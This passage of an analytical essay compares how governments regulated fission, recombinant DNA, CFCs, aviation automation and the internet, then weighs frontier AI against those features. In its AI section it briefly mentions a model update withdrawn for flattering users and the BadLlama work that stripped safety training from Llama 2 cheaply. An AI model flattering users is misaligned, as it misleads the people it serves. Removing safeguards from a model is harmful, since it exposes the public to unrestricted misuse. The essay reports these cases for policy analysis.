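The last step is factor analysis, which combines ratings that move together into a single number, or factor, with little loss of information. For example, participants who call a hazard voluntary usually also call it controllable and well understood. In a 1979 article, *Rating the Risks*, the same psychologists reduced nine characteristics to two factors. A larger study, with 81 hazards and 18 characteristics, produced a similar pair.

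Dread risk combines a perceived lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal outcomes and unfair exposure. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic. People dreaded X-rays much less, although X-rays also involve radiation.

Dread was the better predictor of how much regulation people wanted. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly laypeople wanted it regulated. Slovic repeated the finding in a 1987 *Science* article that made the psychometric method widely known. Experts' judgements of risk depended much less on dread and mostly followed the number of people each hazard kills in a year.

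### How the technologies ranked

Four groups ranked the same 30 hazards by risk, with 1 as the riskiest. The Active Club was a business and professional group.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Spray cans | 14 | 13 | 23 | 26 |
| Commercial aviation | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
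| Home appliances | 29 | 27 | 27 | 22 |

Nuclear power best fits the idea that fear leads to strict rules. Laypeople ranked its risk so high largely because of the disasters they imagined. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. A 1975 government study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill about 3,300 people promptly, and that its chance was about one in two million in any year with 100 reactors running. The public had some reason for doubt, though, since an official review later concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty.

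But Congress passed the main fission laws more than twenty years before these surveys, so the fear the psychologists measured can't explain those laws. It helps more in explaining what happened to the industry in the 1970s. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that opponents had caused costly delays in licensing and building reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island.

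Aircraft makers need approval before they sell a new model and American carmakers don't, yet every group thought cars were the greater risk, which is the reverse of what the idea predicts. Dread fits this difference in regulation better than overall risk does, because the larger study found that people dreaded commercial aviation but not cars. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people who could do nothing to prevent it. However, aviation companies had their own reasons for wanting federal rules in the 1920s, and none of these participants rated autopilots.

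DNA technology was near the unknown end of the 81-hazard map and on the dread side. Slovic and his colleagues thought that accidents involving unfamiliar hazards would cause more alarm because people learn more from those accidents. To test this, they asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. In one, a mysterious illness killed ten recombinant DNA workers, and in another, 27 people died when a bus skidded on ice. The women wanted more effort to prevent a repeat when an accident suggested that something was out of control, and the number of deaths made no difference.

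In a second study, 78 students judged how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. Dread and unknown risk together predicted their answers closely, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 is a perfect match). This could make Birkland's theory of focusing events easier to test, because the ratings predict that a small reactor accident will matter more than a large bus crash. However, students' answers about imaginary accidents are weak evidence of how Congress would vote.

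The internet was on neither list of hazards.

### The spray-can problem

Spray cans are the hardest case to reconcile with a theory that fear drives regulation. Laypeople ranked them in the middle of the list or lower, and experts ranked them 26th, yet federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans. All four groups thought smoking, alcohol and motorcycles were much riskier, and none of those faced a ban.

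The survey's wording partly explains this. Participants judged the risk of dying from "spray cans", and the item did not mention CFCs or ozone. Some may have thought of a can exploding, or of deaths that year, although the feared skin cancers were decades away. Refrigerators also contained CFCs, but the list covered them under home appliances, which were near the bottom.

The question about government action was also narrow. A score above 1 meant that society should take "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practise", and a score below 1 meant that the risk of death could rise before such action was necessary. Participants did not have to consider what the action would cost, yet a government may sensibly ban a minor hazard that is cheap to replace, as CFC sprays were, and not ban a major one that is expensive to replace.

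Participants also disagreed about spray cans in a way the averages do not show. Spray cans were one of only four hazards for which people who saw more potential for catastrophe also saw noticeably more risk. Perhaps some were thinking of the ozone layer and others of a can of hairspray. A worried minority can reduce a product's sales and write to legislators even if the average person is not very afraid.

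These points make the result less damaging to a theory based on fear, but mild average fear was enough for a ban when the substitute was cheap, while much greater fear of motorcycles did not lead to one. The theory therefore has to include the cost of acting on fear.

### What the averages hide

Most of the early results compare the average ratings of different hazards. Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 laypeople to see whether the same pattern held among individuals. Across the 30 hazards, dread and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68. Among people rating the same hazard, the correlation averaged only 0.19.

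Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Dread accounts for about 46% of the differences in perceived risk between hazards (0.68²), but only about 4% of the differences between people judging the same hazard (0.19²). Americans dread nuclear power more than bicycles, which helps explain why they think it is riskier. But differences in dread explain little of why one neighbour worries about a reactor more than another does.

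Individual answers are also noisier than averages, because people make careless mistakes and use the scales differently. And if everyone dreads a hazard equally, dread cannot explain why they disagree about it. One group of researchers therefore recruited 367 people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relationships among these people that others had found between hazards.

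Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued that averaging people's ratings had made the psychometric model look much more powerful than it was, and that its usual characteristics explained only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' perceptions of risk. He got better predictions by also asking whether people thought a technology tampered with nature, which the original lists of characteristics had left out.

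Sjöberg's criticism of averaged survey responses matters more for psychology than for the history of regulation. A legislature deciding whether to regulate reactors more strictly than bicycles responds to differences between technologies, and the averages describe those differences fairly well. They are much less useful for identifying the organised minorities who often get laws passed or blocked.

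The link between perceived risk and wanting the risk reduced holds up better, with a correlation of 0.81 across hazards and 0.43 across individuals. However, some of this correlation may come from respondents wanting to appear consistent after calling a hazard very risky, which would make them reluctant to say that nothing needed to be done about it.

### Whether rules make people afraid

The rules could also have caused the fear. A family that receives an evacuation plan for a nearby nuclear plant may reasonably conclude that the plant is dangerous. Nuclear power had already been under special rules for decades when the psychologists asked Americans about it.

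Nobody has isolated this effect for the five technologies, but Slovic and colleagues describe a similar one. An engineer who lists every way that nuclear waste could leak from a salt bed, and explains why each is improbable, may leave an audience more worried, because the list makes a leak easier to imagine. Leading DNA researchers soon regretted drawing attention to remote hazards, because the public debate grew more frightening. Their warning came before both the fear and the rules, so someone reading a survey that found the two together could mistake one for the cause of the other.

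It is also hard to tell how far news coverage shapes people's fears, because editors may print what readers already worry about. The psychologists compared people's guesses about how often various things kill Americans with the deaths that two newspapers reported. The guesses matched the coverage closely, even after the psychologists allowed for the true death rates. Both newspapers wrote about homicide far more than its share of deaths would justify, and people overestimated how often it kills.

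Regulation can also reduce fear. Commercial aviation's middling rank may reflect decades of licensing that made flying safer and reassured passengers. If so, a technology could be strictly regulated partly because people once feared it, and rank low in a later survey because the regulation worked. To separate the two effects, researchers would need surveys that asked people the same questions before and after a rule took effect. It is unclear whether the ratings of spray cans all predate the federal ban of 1978, because the League study first appeared as a 1977 report but the comparison of four groups came out in 1979.

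### What people want for AI

Researchers can survey people about AI regulation while governments are still deciding what to do. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In every country the average respondent agreed that AI needs regulation, with averages from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China on a scale from 1 to 7.

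Agreeing with such a statement costs nothing, so Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a choice experiment. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. Three pairs concerned AI in the workplace, three policing and three warfare. A computer randomly varied three things about each proposal:

- its aim, either protecting people's safety or strengthening innovation;
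- who would write it, either governments or technology firms;
- its level, either national or international.

The combinations were random, so any difference in how often respondents chose safety and innovation proposals must come from the aim itself. On average, respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap slightly understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, respondents chose safety roughly 61% of the time. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each.

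The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the gap was too small to rule out chance. If they had no preference, a gap at least that large would appear about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. India's result was also borderline, and both countries' results met the cutoff when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the weights that correct for underrepresented groups. They suggest that people in both countries may care more about growth led by technology. Chinese respondents were nonetheless the most supportive of regulation in general, so support for regulation is a separate attitude from wanting it to put safety first.

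Respondents favoured safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk to society rather than an opportunity, thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made no clear difference. These findings resemble the earlier ones on dread and unknown risk, but Lundgren and Tallberg asked only one general question about risk and one about predictability, and did not measure dread. Their experiment shows that a safety aim makes a proposal more popular, but because they could not randomly assign people's fears, the evidence that fear increases the demand for safety is only correlational.

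The survey also provides little evidence about attitudes to the most capable models. Respondents were not asked to choose between licensing developers and leaving them under ordinary law, and a proposal to protect workers from AI could be a small change to employment law. Someone could favour every safety proposal in the experiment without wanting a separate system of governance for AI.

The gap between experts and the public looks different for AI than it did for nuclear power. In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, against 56% of the experts. Yet 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that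 it would go too far. People who differ widely in optimism can evidently want similar amounts of regulation, which is another reason not to treat demand for regulation as a simple measure of fear.

### Whether officials act on it

Public opinion can influence what regulators do. Bostrom recounts in *Risk Perceptions* that experts at the EPA ranked 31 environmental problems in 1987 and put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. Polls at about the same time found the public most worried about chemical waste and water pollution. The EPA's report on the ranking concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' views. But the EPA already existed and could move money between problems. Creating a new agency or treaty takes more than that, and opponents have more chances to stop it.

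Surveys cannot show whether a preference will become law, because respondents do not have to accept the drawbacks of the rules they choose or say whether those rules would change their vote. Lundgren and Tallberg consider the American approach to AI, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, further from what people want, including Americans, than the approach of any other major power. They also found that respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than other respondents. Legislators and company executives mostly belong to that group, so the people who write the rules or lobby over them may be less concerned than the public.

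## Comparing the cases and looking beyond them

Public fear does not explain why the United States banned most CFC spray cans but left motorcycles on sale. The five features on the usual list may explain such differences better. If a feature matters, it should be present where governments made strict special rules and absent where they did not.

### Scoring the five technologies

The scores below describe what the rule-makers believed at the time. A question mark means a reasonable person could reverse the score.

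| | Fission (1946) | Recombinant DNA (1976) | CFCs (1987) | Aviation automation (1988) | Internet (1996–98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No? |
| Speed | Yes | Yes? | No? | No | Yes |
| Autonomy | No? | Yes | No | Yes | No? |
| Dual use | Yes | No? | No | No? | Yes |
| Expert alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No? | No? |
| *Has its own body or treaty* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
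| *Rules control who may make or release it* | Yes | Yes, for federally funded work | Yes | No | No |
| *Departs from ordinary liability or product law* | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, by granting relief |

Every fatal accident is irreversible for its victims, so irreversibility counts here only if the harm or the technology would persist after people stopped using the technology. CFCs stay in the air for decades, bacteria keep dividing, and no government could erase foreign physicists' knowledge of how to build a bomb. Aircraft don't meet this test because an airline can ground them. The internet is a doubtful case because banks and shops soon came to depend on it, but legislators in 1996 did not treat this dependence as a danger. The White House was more worried that tariffs on online trade would become permanent.

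CFCs count as slow because production had hardly grown for a decade and the damage built up over generations. But governments took thirteen years to get from the first warning to a treaty, so the hazard was arguably developing faster than they could respond. Recombinant DNA counts as fast because one enzyme made the experiments easy within about two years, although the biologists kept up by pausing.

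A nuclear chain reaction runs without anyone deciding each step, but in 1946 people feared that governments might drop the bomb, not that it might go off by itself. The Morris worm had spread across the internet by itself in 1988, but Congress was thinking about what people posted when it wrote the 1996 law.

The organisers at Asilomar knew about biological weapons but kept them off the agenda, so the "no" for dual use describes their rules more accurately than it describes the technology. Autopilots also steer missiles, but the officials who certified airliners were not concerned with that use.

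Experts did raise concerns about some of these technologies. An FAA team criticised cockpit automation, but only in 1996, and it was trying to improve the existing rules. GAO warned in 1989 that a slightly different worm could be very destructive, and intelligence officials were alarmed about encryption, but neither case was much like two chemists telling the public to stop using a product.

### Which features fit

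Rules count as strict here if they were made specifically for the technology and control who may make or release it. Fission, recombinant DNA and CFCs had such rules. Autopilots needed approval, but under the general system for aircraft. Nobody needed permission to launch a website. A feature looks necessary if all three strictly regulated technologies had it, and sufficient if neither of the other two did.

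Speed, autonomy and dual use are neither necessary nor sufficient for strict rules. CFCs got strict rules without having any of these traits. The internet was fast and dual-use, and autopilots were autonomous, but neither technology got strict rules of its own.

Irreversibility and expert alarm pass both tests, but they have identical scores in all five cases, so this comparison cannot separate them. They are probably linked, since scientists have more reason to go to the newspapers about harm that nobody can undo. Their match with the strict cases could also be luck. If the scores were assigned by coin toss, each feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of matching the strict cases exactly, and the chance that at least one of five features would match is about 15%.

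Nine of the 25 feature scores have question marks, but reversing them would change only some of the results. Autonomy and dual use would still be neither necessary nor sufficient, because the scores that rule them out are not in doubt. If CFCs were scored as fast, speed would look necessary, but it still would not be sufficient, because the internet was fast too. Irreversibility and alarm stay necessary however the doubtful scores are settled, but each would stop being sufficient if the internet's score for it changed to "yes".

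The claim that strict rules *require* irreversibility also fails outside the five cases. The United States began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1926, even though grounding aeroplanes would have reversed their spread. The claim that strict rules require expert alarm fits this example only if Billy Mitchell's attack on the military after the *Shenandoah* crash counts as a warning about aviation.

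None of the five features matches either of the other two tests for a bespoke regime: whether a technology has its own body or treaty, and whether it has special liability or product law. The internet meets both tests. The list of features may therefore help explain restrictions, but it does not help explain special treatment in general.

### Four other conditions

Four conditions that are not on the usual list could have done some of the work.

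| | Fission | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Aviation automation | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Few producers or ready substitutes | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | No |
| State security interest | Yes | No? | No | No | Yes |
| Focusing event | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |

A control point makes strict rules practical, but someone in government still has to want them. All three strictly regulated technologies had a control point: uranium and enrichment plants, federal research grants, or a few dozen chemical producers. But airliners have one too, since a manufacturer cannot sell a new model without a certificate. The National Science Foundation had one over the internet while it ran the backbone, and chose to give it up.

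Having few producers does not look necessary, because many university laboratories could join pieces of DNA. On a generous scoring, the weakened bacteria might count as a substitute, since they let most experiments continue. Having few producers is not sufficient either, since only a handful of companies make large airliners.

A state security interest is neither necessary nor sufficient for a technology to get its own system of governance. CFCs got one without any such interest, and the internet did not, even though it began as a military project. In the case of fission, the security interest aided control at home, where it helped persuade Congress to accept state ownership of plutonium, but hindered international control by making both Washington and Moscow unwilling to hand their programmes to an international agency.

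Focusing events don't explain the pattern any better. The biologists paused their work although nobody had fallen ill. The 737 MAX crashes led only to repairs to the existing system, and the Morris worm led only to a small emergency team. The ozone hole is marked "partly" because it frightened the public as a disaster would, but scientists had found it through a series of measurements.

### What raised concern and what shaped the rules

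Irreversibility and expert alarm can help explain why officials worried about fission, recombinant DNA and CFCs, but not why the United States owned its plutonium, attached conditions to its biology grants and signed a treaty on CFCs. Those choices make more sense given what the government already controlled. It owned the plants that made plutonium in 1946 and paid for most of the research in 1976, but in 1987 much of the world's CFC production was in other countries, beyond the reach of American law.

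Rules for the same technology varied while its features stayed much the same, which supports this explanation. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954, although plutonium was no safer than it had been in 1946. The NIH's rules bound universities but not drug companies doing the same experiments.

Experts who raise concern about a technology sometimes also shape its rules. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA also proposed matching the precautions to the risk, and the NIH did so. Experts with access to an agency can influence the details of its rules, whereas the chemists who warned about CFCs in 1974 could only ask for a ban.

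### Vermeer's comparison

Vermeer's 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy parts of their governance for AI. His table therefore offers lessons and was not designed to test causes, but it partly overlaps with the comparison here.

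He scores each technology on four characteristics: security or safety risks, dual use, high barriers to entry, and controllable physical assets. Nuclear technology has all four. Only the internet gets a "no" for risk, only genetic engineering for dual use, and only encryption for controllable assets. Barriers to entry were low for encryption and genetic engineering, and fell over time for the internet.

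On these scores, risk looks like the best explanation, since the internet is the only one of the four that governments did not try to restrict. But Vermeer is more cautious in his text, writing that the internet "may pose the lowest security risks among these four" and that its developers worried about privacy and information security almost from the start. By "no" he seems to mean that nobody saw an open threat to human life or national security when the internet began. That is fair for the early 1970s but less so for the 1990s, when Congress wrote its main internet law, because the Morris worm had already disrupted the network.

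The "no" for genetic engineering is harder to defend. In a footnote, Vermeer limits it to policies at the time of Asilomar, and he sets biological weapons aside because international law bans them. But a ban does not remove a technology's military uses, and governments would have had little reason to ban weapons that nobody could make. According to the South Seattle Emerald, a statement issued with the final Asilomar declaration mentioned biological warfare, "gently and weakly".

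The Soviet Union had already started to act on the idea. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to do so to 1969–1971, around the time President Nixon ended the American offensive programme. From about 1972, the Soviet programme sought to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses that were better weapons than natural strains. Part of the pressure came from Soviet biologists, whose field had fallen behind and who used the military promise of genetic engineering to bring it into the country. The official documents are still secret, so this account relies largely on former employees who did not have the highest clearances. There is little doubt that the programme existed, though, since President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. American officials did not know about it in 1976, so it cannot have influenced the NIH's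 rules.

If both doubtful scores become "yes", all four technologies have risks and dual use, so neither characteristic can explain why governments treated them differently. Controllable assets would then matter more to the comparison. Encryption is the only technology without them, and the only one whose restrictions collapsed. The internet had them, but governments still didn't regulate it strictly, which again suggests that a control point makes restriction possible but doesn't cause it.

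Vermeer's advice on AI relies partly on the same distinction. He thinks elements of the nuclear model may be useful if AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on assets that governments can monitor. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and looks to the governance of genetic engineering instead.

### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide has the same feature scores as CFCs. It stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, builds up slowly, does not act on its own, and is not a weapon. Experts have warned about it loudly since at least the 1980s, and Sunstein traces the scientific idea behind the warnings to an 1896 paper. If the five features determined the rules, carbon dioxide and CFCs should have got similar treaties.

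In 1987 the US Senate voted 80–2 to ask President Reagan for strong action on ozone, but in 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol went ahead without the United States and put no limits on China's emissions. Sunstein reports that between 1990 and 2004, US emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell almost to zero while US greenhouse gas emissions grew rapidly. Nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chooses its own target.

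Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and The New York Times* (2019) points out that for both problems a country bears the cost of its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. Because this tempts countries to let others pay in both cases, the temptation alone cannot explain the difference between them. But it was weaker for ozone, because on Sunstein's figures the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them.

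The conditions outside the list also differ. Fossil fuel has far more users than CFCs had producers. Far fewer companies mine coal and pump oil, which provides a control point of a sort, but restricting them raises prices for everyone else. Substitutes for coal and oil were expensive in 1997. Skin cancer is easier to picture than a change in average temperature, and Sunstein notes that Americans who halved their purchases of aerosol sprays did nothing similar about climate change. Some cold countries may gain from a little warming, but hardly anyone gains from more ultraviolet light.

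All these differences favor the same outcome, so the carbon dioxide case cannot show which of them mattered most. It does show that irreversibility and expert alarm together are not sufficient.

### Leaded petrol

Alarm and irreversibility do not guarantee rules even when there is also a control point, because the company that makes regulation practical can also fight it. In the case of leaded petrol, a single company, the Ethyl Corporation, sold nearly all the lead additive used in the United States for more than twenty years. Lead also stays in soil for generations. Robert Kehoe's reassurances and the industry's lobbying delayed strict rules until about half a century after the first expert warnings.

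The eventual move to unleaded petrol owed a lot to smog. Catalytic converters clean a car's exhaust, but lead ruins them, so carmakers that needed converters also needed unleaded petrol. They became powerful allies of lead's opponents, despite having no particular interest in lead poisoning. Vogel (2003), in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*, dates the American requirement for converters to a law of 1970 and the European Union's to 1989, a gap that can't be explained by how poisonous lead was, since that was the same in both places.

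### One hundred risks in Europe and the United States

A single famous example, such as leaded petrol, can mislead. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) examined how often the two treated the same risk differently. The list of 2,878 risks that Wiener and colleagues later used in their argument with Vogel comes from this study.

The researchers first collected every list of risks they could find in surveys and official rankings since 1970. This gave them 11,992 entries from 252 sources. They removed entries about other parts of the world and a few that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift. They then merged duplicates, such as "police work" and "being a policeman". That left 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100 at random.

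For each of the 100 risks, they compared Europe's official rules with America's in every year from 1970 to 2004. A year scored +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers could not tell. They then averaged the 35 yearly scores, so the result depends on how early each government acted as well as on whose rules were stricter.

Leaded petrol can illustrate the arithmetic, though it may not have been in the sample. By Vogel's dates, the United States was stricter from 1970 to 1988, which gives 19 years at −1. If the rules were equally strict for the next 16 years, those years score 0 and the average is −19/35, or −0.54. The researchers also rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3. With a confidence of 2 throughout, the weighted average would be two-thirds of −0.54, or −0.36.

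They found these patterns:

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became stricter relative to the United States | 21 |
| United States became stricter relative to Europe | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complex | 12 |

Across all the risks and years, the average score was 0.04 when weighted and −0.02 when unweighted, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Hammitt and colleagues found a slight shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990, but by 2004 it amounted to less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Two researchers had scored every risk separately before agreeing on a final figure, and their separate scores differed by about 0.1 on average. The shift appears in both researchers' scores, but it is no larger than the average difference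 between them.

Besides leaving out enforcement, the study gives a minor risk the same weight as a major one. Older European rules were also harder to trace than American ones, which could have made the United States look stricter in the early years.

### The same hazard under different rules

The averages suggest that neither Europe nor the United States was generally more cautious, but the two differed over many particular risks. The researchers found no rules on either side for 12 of the 100 risks and recorded those as ties. Europe and the United States differed at some point on 67 of the other 88, or about three-quarters. Some of those differences may be scoring errors, but the researchers also recorded a tie whenever they could not decide, which would hide real differences.

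A hazard has the same physical features under any government, so those features cannot explain why one government regulates it more strictly than another. In a 1983 comparison of liquefied gas terminals, quoted by Vogel, California's criteria would have ruled out the site Britain chose in Scotland, while Britain's would have allowed any of the sites proposed in California, including the first one suggested, Los Angeles harbour.

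Local interests explain some of these differences. Norway and Sweden, which made no CFCs, banned them in spray cans in the late 1970s. The European Community, which had large producers, settled in 1980 for a 30% cut from 1976 levels. A British expert whom Vogel quotes had reason to believe that officials chose the figure because industry could meet it without much difficulty. But the United States, also a major producer, banned most CFC sprays. Vogel gives more weight in the American case to public distrust of officials and to how easily campaigners could influence regulators.

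Recent experience also matters. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects abroad, Congress made it much harder to get a new medicine approved. An official American study later found that 13 of the 14 important new drugs it followed had reached European patients years before American ones. Wiener and colleagues conclude that differences between European and American regulation usually come from particular crises, institutions and people, rather than from a general European or American attitude to risk. Europe has been more cautious about genetically modified food, for instance, but the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease spreading through donated blood.

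The features may still matter. Hammitt and colleagues compared two governments' rules for the same risk, and did not ask whether both regulate reactors more strictly than bicycles. A feature could explain much of why governments regulate some hazards more strictly than others, even if it doesn't explain why two countries regulate the same hazard differently. Officials in two countries can also hold different beliefs about the same feature. In the mid-1980s, American negotiators warned that the ozone layer might suddenly collapse, and European leaders accused them of scaremongering.

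## Which of the features frontier AI has

European leaders who suspected Americans of exaggerating the danger to the ozone layer could wait for measurements by government scientists, but most of the evidence about frontier AI comes from the companies that build it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models, choose which test results and incident reports to publish, and they attract customers when a model looks powerful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checks some of their claims, but the companies control much of the data it needs.

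A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as a useful assistant. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a code editor, that let it carry out a task over many steps.

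### Irreversibility: published weights and hosted models

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights, which then spread like any other file. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. Meta had no way to recall the copies.

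Nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure (Makrehchi, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, 2025), while models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Publishing the weights also puts safeguards beyond the developer's control. Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023).

Most of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, and customers pay for access, so a developer can withdraw a model or limit who can use it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. Google let only selected users try Gemini 4 Argon when it introduced the model in September 2026, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

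Withdrawing a hosted model can still be awkward because users can come to depend on it, as they did on the internet, which made the internet hard to undo. In a small example of this, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu in August 2025, and customers complained so much that it restored the model for paying users about a day later.

A downloaded model with a trillion weights needs several expensive data-centre chips to run at a useful speed, whereas an escaped bacterium would have needed only a human gut to grow in. So a government that had lost control of the model file could, in principle, still restrict the chips.

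In the fission, recombinant DNA and CFC cases, people feared something that would persist after everyone stopped using the technology. Published weights fit that description, but the most capable models mostly do not yet. At the end of 2026 the best downloadable models trailed the best hosted ones by some months. If that gap remains, withdrawing a dangerous hosted model would leave some time before a downloadable one could do the same things, but theft of the weights could remove that delay.

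### Speed: rapid progress and disputed acceleration

Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index of model ability, while the full-size model Google had released more than seven months earlier scored 30. Hardly anyone disputes that models are improving quickly, but people disagree about whether the improvement is accelerating.

The most striking evidence of acceleration concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 50%, its loss on that word is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 80%, the loss is 0.22. The average loss over many words is the model's log-perplexity.

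In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) and proposed it as a basis for shared safety standards. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, a model that gave the correct next word a typical probability of 50% would give it about 51% after a year at the old rate and about 58% after a year at the new one.

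The factor of seven probably exaggerates how much overall progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from the later stage of training. Loss does not measure that stage, so the old rate understated progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released his company's own falling curve in December and listed the same omission among the measure's features (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's sample of code was also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the line is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible.

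The bend may also reflect a one-time catch-up. gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the fast rate should fade when the backlog runs out, but nine months of data is not enough to tell whether it will.

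METR's staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general ability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot properly check that guess.

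The acceleration could also come from training models to reason at length, rather than from AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started this training, and that Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Agents in 2024 were too weak to explain the first jump. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later, in which case each company had one jump and the industry did not double its pace twice. The research group Epoch AI also found the earlier acceleration on some measures, but not on a coding test that allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, which suggests that progress is fastest at what developers train for.

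Google reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. The following month, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems helping to improve their successors, was a significant factor in the lab's recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). Both statements could be true if AI did much of the coding but a slower step still set the overall pace. The statements also had different purposes, since Kavukcuoglu was explaining his lab's success to a newspaper and the report was about safety.

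Outsiders are finding it harder to settle such disputes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

In the earlier cases, speed mattered relative to how quickly institutions could respond, and by that standard frontier AI is fast even if its progress does not accelerate. The European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act, and ChatGPT appeared midway, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. But the internet was fast in the same sense, and the Clinton White House gave its speed as a reason not to legislate.

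### Autonomy: research tasks and the 2026 incidents

OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish a research task without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

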